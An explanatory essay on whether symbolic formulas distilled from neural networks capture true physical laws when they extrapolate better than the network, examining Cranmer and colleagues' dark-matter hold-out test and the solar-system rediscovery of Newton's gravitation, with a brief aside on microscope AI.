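# Does a formula distilled from a neural network capture a true law if it extrapolates better than the network?

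## How a network is turned into a formula and tested outside its training range

To distill a neural network into a formula, researchers train the network on data and then fit a short mathematical expression to the inputs and outputs of the network or one of its parts. A trained network may predict very well, but whatever it has learned about the data is stored in thousands of numbers with no individual meaning. A physicist can compare a formula with known theory or work out what it implies for cases nobody has measured.

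Sometimes the formula also predicts better than the network it came from on cases outside the range of the training data. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, reported this for a formula about dark matter, and took it as a sign of how well simple symbolic models describe the universe. The result is surprising because the formula was originally an approximation of the network. Whether it makes the formula a law of nature depends a good deal on how the researchers derived the formula and what they tested it against.

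### A network for two planets

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. To train the network, a researcher feeds it examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

The 2020 experiments used a graph network, which treats objects as nodes and computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each connected pair. Suppose there are two planets, A and B, and the task is to predict A's acceleration. One part of the network, the message function, takes the properties of both planets (mass, position and so on) and returns the message from B to A. If there is a third planet, C, the network also computes a message from C to A and adds the two messages. A second part, the node function, takes this sum and A's own properties and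 returns A's acceleration.

The message corresponds to a force, the sum to the net force, and the node function to Newton's second law, in which acceleration is the net force divided by the mass. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (Cranmer, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which describes an earlier version of the method, builds on this correspondence. But the training data don't include forces. In the 2020 version, the training error is the mean absolute difference between predicted and true accelerations, plus some penalty terms. A message could just as well contain B's raw properties, leaving the node function to compute all the physics, which the 2019 paper calls cheating.

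To fix this, researchers limit the message. They either allow it only as many numbers as the force has components (two in a plane, three in space), or allow a hundred and add a penalty on their size, so that most shrink to almost zero. The argument for why this should work ignores mass. Let φ be the node function of planet A, eₖ the message from body k, and fₖ the force from that body. If the network predicts perfectly for any number of bodies, then φ(eₖ) = fₖ when there is one sender, and φ(Σeₖ) = Σfₖ = Σφ(eₖ) when there are several, so φ is linear. If φ is also invertible, each message must be a linear transformation of the true force, such as a rotation or a stretch. Both papers offer this argument as a sketch, and it depends on the assumption of perfect prediction.

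So a message formula can look scrambled and still be right. For simulated bodies in a plane whose attraction falls off as 1/r, the 2019 search returned (0.46m₂Δy − 1.55m₂Δx)/r² for one message component. Here m₂ is the mass of the sending body, Δx and Δy are its displacements from the receiver, and r is the distance between them. The formula is a weighted sum of the two components of a 1/r force, which are proportional to m₂Δx/r² and m₂Δy/r² because the force points along (Δx/r, Δy/r).

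### Searching for the formula

After training, the researchers run the network over its training examples and record the message function's inputs and outputs. The 2020 team took 5,000 such records for each test and kept the message component that varied most. To make the search for a formula easier, they gave it displacements and distances instead of raw positions.

From this point on, the search fits formulas to the network. Success is measured by fidelity, which is how closely a formula reproduces the network's output. High fidelity on familiar data is weak evidence of high fidelity on other data. In *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026), formulas could match a network well on data like its training data but diverge from it on data from another distribution.

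The search method is symbolic regression. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the equation in advance, such as a straight line, and the computer finds the constants, such as the slope. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes symbolic regression as a search for both the form and the constants, carried out by combining operations from a given set. The 2020 operator set contained arithmetic, powers, exponentials, logarithms, comparisons and an if-then function.

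Programs usually store a candidate formula as an expression tree, with variables and constants at the tips of the branches and operations where branches join. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes how PySR, a widely used program, evolves such trees. It starts with populations of small random expressions. It then compares a few drawn at random, usually picks the fittest, and alters a copy of it. The change is either a mutation, which might turn addition into multiplication, or a crossover, which swaps branches between two trees. The new expression replaces the oldest member of the population, not the worst one, which keeps the search from settling too early. Periodically, the program simplifies the algebra and tunes the constants with a standard numerical optimiser. Throughout the search, it keeps the most accurate formula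 found at each level of complexity. Complexity is by default the number of nodes in the tree, so 3.2 + x₁ counts as three.

The 2020 team also tried running this search directly on the planets, without a network. They gave a search program the features of every body in a six-body system, and it returned a meaningless equation that fitted badly. A direct search is hard because the possibilities multiply. If the answer consists of one function inside another, and each has a billion candidates, there are 10¹⁸ combinations to search. If a network has already learned the two functions separately, the program can search for them one at a time, which leaves two billion candidates.

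What comes out of the search is a list of candidates, the accuracy-complexity front: formulas for which no other candidate is both simpler and more accurate. Someone still has to choose. Cranmer and colleagues took the formula with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity, −Δlog(error)/Δ(complexity). Here is part of the 2020 list for the 1/r force, with the scores that follow from the published errors. (This version counted complexity with extra weight on operations such as exp and log.)

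| Complexity | Formula for the message component | Mean absolute error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δx/r² | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx)/r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 0.466 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The error falls more than fivefold between complexity 14 and 16 and then barely changes, so the rule selects the formula at complexity 16, which has the form of the true force. Other scoring rules may rank the same formulas differently.

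The last step is to put the formula into the network in place of the part it describes, or to combine the formulas for all the parts into one equation. By this point there are two sources of error, because the network only approximates the data and the formula only approximates the network. Cranmer and colleagues therefore kept only the functional form and refitted its constants to the original training data. After this refit, the formula that is later compared with the network is no longer a pure copy of it. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), a general software package for the method, offers a variant in which the formula stays fixed and the rest of the network trains further around it.

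These steps do not guarantee that the search will recover the true law. The 2020 search produced the formula (0.041 + m₂·IF(Δz > 0, 0.021, 0.067))/r from a network with unsqueezed messages, trained on a 1/r force in three dimensions. In this formula, the strength of the pull jumps when the other body crosses the plane Δz = 0.

### Four ways of leaving the training range

Extrapolation means prediction outside the training range, but a range has several edges.

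A test can use *new input values*. For example, the training planets might be at most ten units apart and the test planets fifty units apart. *MOT-SR* (2026) trains on a central box of input values and tests on everything outside it, and *Asymptotics-guided learning and symbolic regression for dispersive resonances* (2026) withholds the top fifth of a chosen parameter's values.

A test can involve *new output values*, which lie outside the range in the training data. For example, heavy planets and short distances may both be common in the training data but never occur together. A heavy planet at a short distance would then produce a larger acceleration than any in the data. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) separates this case from new inputs. One of its tests uses familiar families of materials but withholds the materials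 whose energy lies beyond a threshold. The dark-matter test also involved new output values, since it withheld the halos with the highest density.

Predicting *later times* poses a different difficulty because small errors compound. Forecasting an orbit, for example, requires running a model of acceleration repeatedly, with each step starting from the result of the one before. Tan and colleagues worked with the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, in which such errors grow exponentially.

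A test can also use *new physical conditions*, changing something that stayed constant throughout the training data, such as the strength of gravity or whether the planets move through gas. If a quantity never varied, the model may have no input for it, with its value absorbed into a fitted constant. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) uses three training sets, each made at a different undisclosed parameter value, and tests predictions at one value between them and one beyond their range. Changing the number of bodies is another test of this kind. The 2019 paper trained networks on four or six bodies and found that those with oversized messages got much worse as more bodies were added.

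The usual way of testing a machine-learning model, a random train-test split, covers none of these cases. The researcher shuffles the data and sets aside a portion for testing, often a fifth. Both portions then follow the same distribution, and most test cases have close neighbours in the training set. *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems* (2026) describes the result as "reconstruction between near-duplicates" and calls this the most common flaw in evaluations in its field. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) reports how many test points lay inside the convex hull of the training points, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Along the main directions in which the data vary, the share was between 46.0% and 99.6%, depending on the dataset. For one dataset, it dropped to 1.3% when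 the calculation included all 14 input features, but a point slightly outside the hull in some minor direction still hardly tests a law.

### What "true law" can mean

Calling a formula a true law can mean any of three things. The narrowest is that the formula has the same functional form as the process that generated the data. If a simulator moved the planets with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², the formula must also give a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², though the constant may differ. This is easy to check in a simulation, because the force law is known. It can't be checked for the dark-matter problem, because nobody has an exact formula for it.

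Another meaning of "true law" is that the formula holds across different conditions, for moons as well as planets, and around other stars. This is a matter of degree. Tan and colleagues point out that Newton's F = ma is accurate in idealised settings and deliberately inexact beyond them, yet most people would still call it a law.

In the most demanding sense, a true law predicts what happens when somebody changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Suppose that in some planetary system the heavier planets orbit farther out. A formula that uses distance from the star as a stand-in for mass could predict very well in that system, but it would go wrong if something moved a heavy planet inward. The hope stated in the 2019 paper was for "explicit causal theories about the world", but observations of undisturbed systems are not always enough to distinguish a cause from a stand-in, even when the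 test points lie far outside the training range.

Bartlett and colleagues give the usual argument for formulas, which is that a formula may extrapolate more reliably if the search captures even an approximation of the true physics. This does not imply the converse, that a formula that extrapolates better has captured a true law.

Whether that works matters to some AI safety researchers. In microscope AI, people train a predictive model, read out what it has learned and act on that knowledge themselves, instead of deploying the model to act for them. The idea draws on a comparison that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, made in *Visualizing Representations* (2015). He likened looking into a network to looking through a telescope, which teaches us something about telescopes but far more about the stars. Evan Hubinger described Olah's proposal in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (November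 2019), a post that also records Olah's doubt that microscopes could compete with AI agents. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger proposed training a predictive model while checking that it performs no optimisation of its own, then using transparency tools to understand what it learned about the data and guide human decisions. A distilled formula is about as clear a readout as one could hope for. But decisions are interventions, often under conditions the data never covered, so anyone relying on the formula needs to know whether it describes the world or only summarises a network.

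A formula may extrapolate better than its network for any of four reasons, or for several at once. The formula may have captured a true law that also holds outside the training data. The network may extrapolate so poorly that even an inaccurate formula can beat it. The search's preference for short formulas may have ruled out complicated expressions that fit the data but fail beyond it. Or the researchers may have largely determined the formula in advance through the operators and inputs they gave the search and the physics they built into the network.

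## The view that better extrapolation shows a law, and the dark-matter experiment

A formula with enough adjustable constants can fit almost any data already in hand. Predicting data that played no part in building the formula is harder, and predicting data outside the training range is harder still, because a wrong formula can be far off there. So when a formula predicts such data well, a natural explanation is that it is true. Philosophers have argued over this kind of inference since the 1840s. In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues applied it to a formula for dark matter that they had distilled from a neural network.

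### Predictions that could have failed

The Victorian philosopher William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result must be true, because it couldn't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill disagreed. He wrote that such predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers should give them much weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate to the present. On one common definition, a theory accommodates the evidence used to build it and predicts any other evidence it fits.

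Karl Popper counted confirmations only if they came from "risky predictions", ones we would have expected to fail if we had never heard of the theory. He thought that passing such a test earns a theory tentative acceptance until something refutes it, but does not make the theory probable. Concluding from a passed test that a law is probably true therefore requires a further argument.

*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) counts Leibniz, Huygens, Peirce and Duhem among those who thought that evidence confirms a theory more strongly if it is found after the theory is proposed. In Maher's thought experiment, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that toss 100 will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most of us would trust the second person's prediction for toss 100 and give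 little weight to the first person's. Someone guessing would get 99 tosses right with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so it is far more likely that the second person has a reliable method.

Marc Lange noticed that the effect disappears if the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. We then trust the watcher about as much as the forecaster, because the pattern is plain from the results. Distilled formulas often look more like Lange's coin than Maher's. If the training data lie close to a straight line, it is not very risky to forecast that the line continues a little further.

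John Worrall denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that Maher found no scientifically significant way for the order to count. For Worrall, it matters whether anyone needed the evidence to fix a free constant in the theory. The wave theory of light, for example, does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can shine a sodium lamp through two slits and compute the wavelength from the pattern of light and dark fringes. The fringes then support that value only for someone who already has reason to accept the wave theory. But if the physicist then uses the wavelength to correctly predict the result of a different experiment, the wave theory itself gains support.

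This applies fairly well to formulas, and it gives the strongest version of the argument. When researchers fit a formula's constants to the training data, a good fit supports those constants, provided the functional form is right, but it is much weaker evidence for the form itself. If the formula then predicts data outside the training range with the same constants, that supports the form too, because the researchers could not have adjusted the formula to fit those data.

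Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober give a more modest reason to value prediction. Real data contain noise, and someone who fits all the data closely may have fitted the noise as well. A formula's success on data that weren't used to fit it is evidence that this didn't happen. That is a good reason to expect more accurate predictions from the same formula, but it doesn't show that the formula is true. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, found "considerable disagreement" among philosophers about the value of successful predictions.

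### The argument in odds

A little probability theory makes it easier to see what people are disagreeing about. Let "success" mean that the formula passes the extrapolation test. Then Bayes' rule gives

odds after = odds before × P(success if law) / P(success if not law)

Suppose a formula has a 20% probability of being a law before the test (odds of 1 to 4), and a true law would pass with 90% probability, since noise or badly fitted constants might make it fail. These hypothetical numbers illustrate how much the conclusion depends on the probability that a formula that isn't a law would also pass.

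| P(success if not law) | Odds after | Probability of a law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| 0.225 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.375 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |

If a wrong formula would pass only one time in twenty, passing makes a formula that seemed unlikely to be a law much more likely than not to be one. Passing barely changes that probability if a wrong formula would pass six times in ten. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe when a hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it if false, which here means a small number in the first column. Nearly everyone in the dispute over distilled formulas can accept the equation and the 0.9, but they disagree about how easily a formula that isn't a law can extrapolate well.

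Anyone who knows how coins behave can calculate that number in Maher's example. Nobody can calculate it for a distilled formula, but it is certainly not zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists false theories with impressive records of new predictions, including Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy.

The number of wrong formulas that pass also depends on what counts as passing. If a formula only has to beat its network, almost any formula will pass when the network is bad enough. Very few wrong formulas would pass if they had to keep their error near zero far outside the training range.

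Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026) come close to the stricter standard in *Complex Equation Learner*, where they call low extrapolation error "a practical proxy for recovering the true governing expression". Their method searches for formulas by training a network whose units are mathematical operations. They evaluated it on ten formulas they wrote themselves, training on 128 points with every input between −2 and 2, then testing on thousands of points with every input between −4 and −2 or between 2 and 4.

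One of the ten formulas divides one quadratic by another. For this formula, PySR's mean squared error, averaged over five runs, was 0.000051 inside the training range and 2.1 outside it. The new method's errors were 0.000000048 inside and 0.00000097 outside. PySR's large error outside the range shows that at least one of its runs had not found the formula, even though both programs seem to have found it when judged only on inputs inside the range.

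So the proxy works well here, but the conditions are unusually favorable. The researchers built a short true formula into every problem, and few false formulas can achieve an error below one in a million. Even a formula that does may not match the true one exactly. For one simple fraction, the new method's formulas had an extrapolation error of about two in a billion but averaged 26.8 nodes, against PySR's 15. Garmaev and colleagues suspect that terms with a negligible effect on the error survive in some runs.

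### Where the starting odds come from

The starting odds are also open to dispute. Barnes (2022), in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, records an objection by P.D. Magnus and Craig Callender that nobody knows how often proposed theories turn out to be true, so nobody knows what the starting odds should be. John Maynard Keynes thought predictions got their apparent force from these odds, because people who propose a theory before seeing the evidence usually have some other ground for it, and that ground is what supports the theory. A search program returns a formula without a physical argument for it, so if the formula deserves decent starting odds, they have to come from somewhere else.

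Cranmer and colleagues argue that because mathematics describes the physical world so well, researchers can use it as "a powerful prior" when building new models. They open their paper with a quotation from the physicist Eugene Wigner and return to him when they discuss the hold-out result. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, Wigner (1960) called the usefulness of mathematics in science "something bordering on the mysterious".

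But Wigner also thought that the uncanny usefulness of mathematics raises the question of whether our physical theories are unique. A student had asked him how we know that a theory with little in common with the present one could not explain just as many phenomena. He admitted, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Eugene Paul Wigner*, that we have no definite evidence against it. So although his essay gives some reason to expect that a short formula will work, it gives no reason to think that only one formula will.

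Miles Cranmer, the paper's lead author, has since argued against part of this reasoning. In his lecture slides *Relativity wasn’t in the training set*, Cranmer (2025) rejects the inference "This model is simple, therefore it's probably true". In his view, scientists call a model simple when they build it from tools that have already proved useful elsewhere. That could still justify reasonable starting odds for a formula made of familiar parts, but the reason would be that the parts have worked before, not that the formula is short.

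### A formula for dark matter

Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. It gathers in clumps called halos, which draw in the ordinary matter that forms stars and galaxies. Cranmer and colleagues wanted to use the properties of a halo and its neighbours to predict how dense the halo's surroundings are.

They used one simulation from a collection called Quijote, at its last time step, which represents the present day. It contains 215,854 halos, each with a mass, a position and a velocity. They linked all halos within 50 distance units of each other, where a unit is about 3 million light years. This gave 30,437,218 one-way links, or about 141 incoming links per halo. (The paper gives an average of 71 neighbours, which seems to count each pair once.)

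The task was to predict the overdensity, δ = (ρ − ⟨ρ⟩)/⟨ρ⟩, where ρ is the smoothed density at the halo's centre and ⟨ρ⟩ is the average density. A halo has δ = 0 if its surroundings have average density and δ = 1 if they are twice as dense as average.

For comparison, the team wrote down a formula of the kind a cosmologist might design by hand:

δ̂ᵢ = C₁ + (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)eᵢ

Mᵢ is the mass of halo i, and eᵢ is the total mass of all other halos within 20 units of it. The three constants come from a fit to the data.

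Then they trained a graph network on the same task, with a hundred message components and the penalty that shrinks the unneeded ones. It left only one component in use. That component had a standard deviation of about 10⁻², and the other 99 were all below 10⁻⁸. So each neighbour contributes a single number, and the network predicts δ from the sum. The team then distilled the message and node functions as before and arrived at

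δ̂ᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where rᵢⱼ is the distance between halos i and j, and the sum runs over the neighbours. There are seven constants. The team also repeated the exercise without giving the network any masses, and got a similar formula with relative speeds in place of neighbours' masses. They explain this by gravity: a heavier halo accelerates things falling towards it to higher speeds, so speed can stand in for mass.

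| Formula | Fitted constants | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| The same value for every halo | 1 | 0.421 |
| Hand-designed | 3 | 0.121 |
| Distilled, without masses | 7 | 0.120 |
| Distilled, with masses | 7 | 0.0882 |

The distilled formula with masses describes this simulation better than the hand-designed one, with an error 27% lower. It has four more constants, but with more than 200,000 halos to fit, four constants can't lower the error that much just by fitting noise.

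### Withholding the densest fifth

To test extrapolation, Cranmer and colleagues withheld every halo with δ above 1, which was 20% of the data. They trained a new network on the remaining 80% and distilled it in the same way, which gave the same functional form as before. They fitted the formula's constants to the same 80%, then compared the network and the formula on the withheld halos.

| | Error on training halos | Error on withheld halos | Ratio |
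|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 | 2.24 |
| Distilled formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 | 1.10 |

On the training halos, the formula's error is 28% larger than the network's, as one would expect of an approximation. On the withheld halos, it is 37% smaller, because the network's error more than doubles while the formula's rises by a tenth. One conference reviewer of Cranmer and colleagues' paper called this test "exciting" and thought it might point to a more general principle. Another complained that the team had not tested generalisation on their simulated particles, where the force laws were known.

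Besides the errors, defenders of the view that the formula is a law can point to the stability of its constants. When the densest fifth of the halos was left out of the fit, none of the seven constants changed by more than 5%. The exponent C₇ changed the most, from 20.3 to 21.3. By Worrall's standard, the withheld halos also count as properly predicted, because finding the formula did not require them. The team already knew the formula from an earlier search that used all the halos, but a second search without the dense ones reached the same form.

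The reported errors seem slightly inconsistent. The formula has an error of 0.0811 on 80% of the halos and 0.0892 on the other 20%, which averages to 0.0827 over all of them. The same form with constants fitted to all the halos should do at least as well, but its reported error is 0.0882. Perhaps the team measured the two errors on different samples, or one of the fits stopped short of the best constants. The gap of 0.0055 is not much smaller than the 0.0081 rise in the formula's error on the withheld halos, so the exact ratio of 1.10 between its errors on the withheld halos and the rest is less reliable than the large difference between the formula and the network.

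Splitting the data by δ, the output, also biases the training and withheld data. Suppose the formula is a true law apart from some random scatter. A halo with a predicted δ of 0.95 may, through scatter, have an actual δ of 1.05, which excludes it from the training data. Another with the same prediction and an actual δ of 0.85 stays in. Near the boundary, actual values in the training data therefore tend to fall below the law's predictions, and a flexible network can fit that bias more closely than a rigid formula can. For the same reason, actual values in the withheld data tend to fall above the predictions. Even a true law would probably do somewhat worse on the withheld halos, so the formula's small rise in error is not evidence against its being a law.

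Judging by the averages, the test also probably did not go far beyond the training data. Every withheld halo has a δ above 1, so the network's average error of 0.142 is less than 15% of their average δ. The network did worse than the formula, but its predictions were not nonsense. For any given central mass, the formula is a straight line in eᵢ, so the hold-out mainly tested whether a line fitted below δ = 1 continues above it.

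### What the formula adds up

There may be a simple reason why it does. The exponent C₇ is about 20, which is very large for a physical law; gravity has an exponent of 2. Cranmer and colleagues explain the distance term by saying that closer halos should matter more, but with such a large exponent, the term hardly distinguishes between near and very near. With the fitted constants, a neighbour gets 99% of full weight at 80% of a critical distance, 50% at the critical distance, 13% at 110% of it, and only 2% at 120%. In effect, the formula adds up what is inside a sphere around the halo.

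The sphere also has a definite radius, the critical distance at which (C₆r)^C₇ equals C₅. With the published constants, this distance is 0.071. The formula without masses also gives 0.071, although its constants are quite different (C₅ is 50.2 instead of 7.06, and C₇ is 13.2).

The constants have no stated distance scale, so converting them to the simulations' units requires a guess. Researchers often divide their inputs by the standard deviation before training a network. The Quijote simulations fill cubes 1,000 units wide, and a coordinate spread evenly over such a cube has a standard deviation of 1,000/√12, or 289 units. If the team rescaled the positions this way, the critical distance is 0.071 × 289, or 20.5 units, which is close to their smoothing radius of 20.

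That would be a remarkable coincidence, and it suggests why the formula succeeds. Smoothing a density means averaging it over a region, and a region's average density is the mass inside it divided by its volume. This is true by definition at any density, including densities above δ = 1. A formula that adds up the mass in the right sphere will therefore extrapolate well whether or not it describes anything about how dark matter behaves, because it partly reproduces the definition of what it predicts. This is an inference from the constants and the description of the target; the team does not present the formula this way.

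The formula can't be only the definition, though, because an empty sphere has δ = −1, whereas the formula gives −0.156 for a halo with no neighbours nearby. The formula uses only halos, and some dark matter lies outside them. Estimating the total from the halos is a real astrophysical problem, and the C₄ term and the division by the central halo's mass presumably help with it. If the formula contains a discovery about dark matter, it is probably in those terms. The hold-out does little to test them separately from the sum.

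The overlap with the definition supports the method in one respect. Nobody gave the network the 20-unit radius. Its links reached out to 50 units, a volume almost sixteen times as large, yet training and distillation narrowed this down to a sphere of what looks like the right size. In the narrowest sense, a true law is a formula that matches the process behind the data. The search may well have recovered part of such a law, although the process here was the researchers' own smoothing.

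### The missing comparison

Cranmer and colleagues do not report the hand-designed formula's error on the withheld halos in the paper or its appendix, though that number would have helped a great deal. In the description of their public code, they list the dark-matter data as optional and mention no test of that formula on those halos. A later demonstration, SymTorch's *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, does not provide the number either, because it repeats the 2020 procedure on simulated particles.

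The hand-designed formula would probably have held up too. For a given central mass, it is also linear in the total mass nearby, and it uses a sphere of 20 units by design. Its error would start out larger, but there is little reason to expect it to double.

If so, the test is not severe. The two formulas can't both be the law, because with the fitted constants, a heavier central halo raises the hand-designed formula's prediction for the same neighbours and lowers the distilled formula's. If both kept a steady error above δ = 1, at least one formula with the wrong form would have passed. P(success if not law) would then look more like 0.6 than 0.05, and the hold-out would barely change the odds. If instead the hand-designed formula had failed badly, the distilled one would have a much stronger claim. The team could have checked this with very little computing.

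There is no exact formula to compare with the distilled formula, so the best remaining test would be whether the distilled formula holds in other simulations and at other times, as a law in the broader sense must. The team tested neither, although Quijote contains many simulations. The average density, the strength of clustering and the age of the universe are the same for all 215,854 halos, so the formula's seven constants may depend on any of them.

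## The solar-system experiment that recovered Newton's law of gravitation

Physicists already have the right formula for orbits in the solar system, but not for dark matter. Three researchers from the dark-matter paper tried the same method on planets and moons with the astrophysicists Pablo Lemos and Niall Jeffrey. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) reported that the search returned Newton's law of gravitation, and that this formula predicted orbits better than the network it came from.

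### Training a network on 31 bodies

The data came from Horizons, a NASA service that gives positions and velocities for bodies in the solar system. The team used 31 bodies, or 465 pairs: the Sun, the planets and the moons heavier than 10¹⁸ kg. They took positions and velocities at 30-minute intervals from January 1980 to January 2013, and computed accelerations from the changes in velocity. They trained on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and kept the last three for validation.

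As in the earlier experiments, a message function returns a force-like vector for each pair of bodies, and the network adds up the vectors acting on each body. The network had received the simulated planets' masses as inputs, but telescope observations don't directly show the masses of real planets. So the team gave each body a single number in place of its mass. They fixed the Sun's number at 1 and tuned the others along with the network's weights during training.

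These numbers can come to represent the bodies' masses because the team built Newton's second and third laws into the network. Following the second law, the network calculates a body's acceleration by dividing the total force on it by its number. Following the third, it computes one force vector for each pair of bodies and reverses it for the second body. Together, the two laws imply that m₁a₁ = −m₂a₂ for the accelerations that two bodies give each other. The Earth accelerates the Moon about 81 times as much as the Moon accelerates the Earth, so the Earth has about 81 times the Moon's mass.

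The learned masses were off by an average of 9.1% across all bodies and ten training runs. The errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect anything else, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. This is expected because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity and affects only the motion of other bodies.

On the validation years, the error in the predicted accelerations was about 0.2%. Lemos and colleagues define this error as the square of the relative difference, so a typical acceleration was wrong by 4 or 5% (the square root of 0.002 is about 0.045). These errors compounded, and the predicted orbits drifted away from the true ones after several months. For comparison, if the Sun's pull on the Earth suddenly became 4% weaker, the Earth would swing outward and its year would grow by about a month.

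### The search and the refit

For the search, the team recorded the network's forces at 500 data points that it hadn't trained on, each a random pair of bodies at a random time. The inputs were the two learned masses, the three components of the displacement, and the distance r, which the team added as an extra. PySR could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, up to a complexity of 40. It tried over one hundred million formulas, and the one with the best score was

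**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r**/r³

Here **r** is the displacement vector and r is its length, so dividing **r** by r³ gives a force that falls off as 1/r², as in Newton's law.

One component of this formula, written with the four permitted operations as G·M₁·M₂·x/(r·r·r), has 13 nodes. The best of the longer formulas had a complexity of 17 and predicted the same orbits as the formula at complexity 13, so the orbits gave no reason to choose between them. The shorter formula had the better score.

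Over the three validation years, the formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network did, even though it used the masses and the constant G that came from the network. *Rediscovering Newton's Gravity and Solar System Properties Using Deep Learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, gives the learned G as 2.88 × 10⁻⁴, against a true value of 2.96 × 10⁻⁴ (in units based on the Sun's mass, the Earth–Sun distance and the day). That is nearly 3% too low, enough to make a predicted Earth year about three weeks too long.

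The team then replaced the network's message function with the formula and refitted the masses and G. The average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. With the new values, the formula predicted orbits as well as Newtonian gravity with the correct masses did.

Newton's formula would be expected to outperform the network even within the training range. A neural network can be slightly too strong at one distance and slightly too weak at another, and these errors build up along an orbit. The formula has one G for all 465 pairs, so it can't make errors of that kind, and the refit could use all the data to estimate a few dozen constants. Lemos and colleagues attribute the formula's advantage to the search's strong bias toward simplicity.

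### What went in beforehand

The team names Newton's second and third laws and two symmetries as essential assumptions. The symmetries are that the laws of motion shouldn't change if the whole solar system is shifted or rotated. A shift doesn't affect the network's input, which contains only displacements between bodies. The team encouraged the rotational symmetry by turning all the data to a random orientation at every training step. This also helped with Uranus and Neptune, which don't complete an orbit in 30 years.

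Lemos and colleagues also say that spherical coordinates and logarithmic scales made the learning easier. The practical reason was the enormous spread of the data. Saturn's moons Mimas and Enceladus come within about 50,000 km of each other, while Saturn and Neptune can be around 6 billion km apart. But the logarithms do more than tame large numbers. The network took in the logarithms of the masses and the distance, and put out the logarithm of the force. Taking logarithms of Newton's law gives

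log F = log G + log M₁ + log M₂ − 2 log r

which is a plain weighted sum of the inputs. In these coordinates, the strength of gravity is about as easy a function as a network could be asked to learn.

The experiment recovered Newton's law of gravitation only when his second law was built into the model. In 2021, Lemos and colleagues tried replacing the division by mass with a second small network that could learn any relation between force and acceleration. The new model fitted the data about as well, but the learned numbers no longer resembled masses, and the search no longer found Newton's formula. The message function could now use an arbitrary function of the mass and the second network could undo it, so the quality of the fit did not reveal the problem.

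In its defence, the team argues that nobody can discover a theory without imposing some constraints. You need mathematical axioms to write any equation, concepts of space and time to describe motion, and a framework such as classical mechanics to state a particular force law. I think we have to grant some form of this, and Newton already had his laws of motion when he worked out gravitation.

Newton's second and third laws don't specify how force depends on distance, so the 1/r² came from the data. *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) makes the same point about its own later rediscovery of the law. It computes forces from the second law before any search begins, and this step doesn't depend on the form of the law of gravitation. In *AI-Newton* (2025), Fang, Jian and colleagues aim to use no prior physical knowledge.

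The experiment also relied on an ingredient that the team doesn't list. Its half-hourly positions were calculated from equations of gravity, although the team describes them as real observations. *The Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE430 and DE431* (Folkner, Williams and colleagues, 2014) explains how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) produces such tables for the planets and the Moon. JPL calculates the orbits, including relativistic corrections and the pull of 343 asteroids, and adjusts the starting positions, masses and other constants until the orbits fit the actual measurements. According to JPL's *Updating to DE440/441 Planetary Ephemeris (Horizons)*, Horizons used these tables from 2013 until it switched to their successors. *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441* (Park, Folkner and colleagues, 2021) shows that the successors were produced in the same way.

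The planetary accelerations that the network learned from were largely the output of a program that already contained Newton's law. JPL's orbit tables match radio measurements of the inner planets to within a kilometre, so a force law that fits the tables to within a few percent also fits the planets. But the experiment was closer to recovering a known formula from a simulation than the phrase "real data" suggests, because the method did not have to cope with the gaps and noise in real measurements.

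### Later times on familiar orbits

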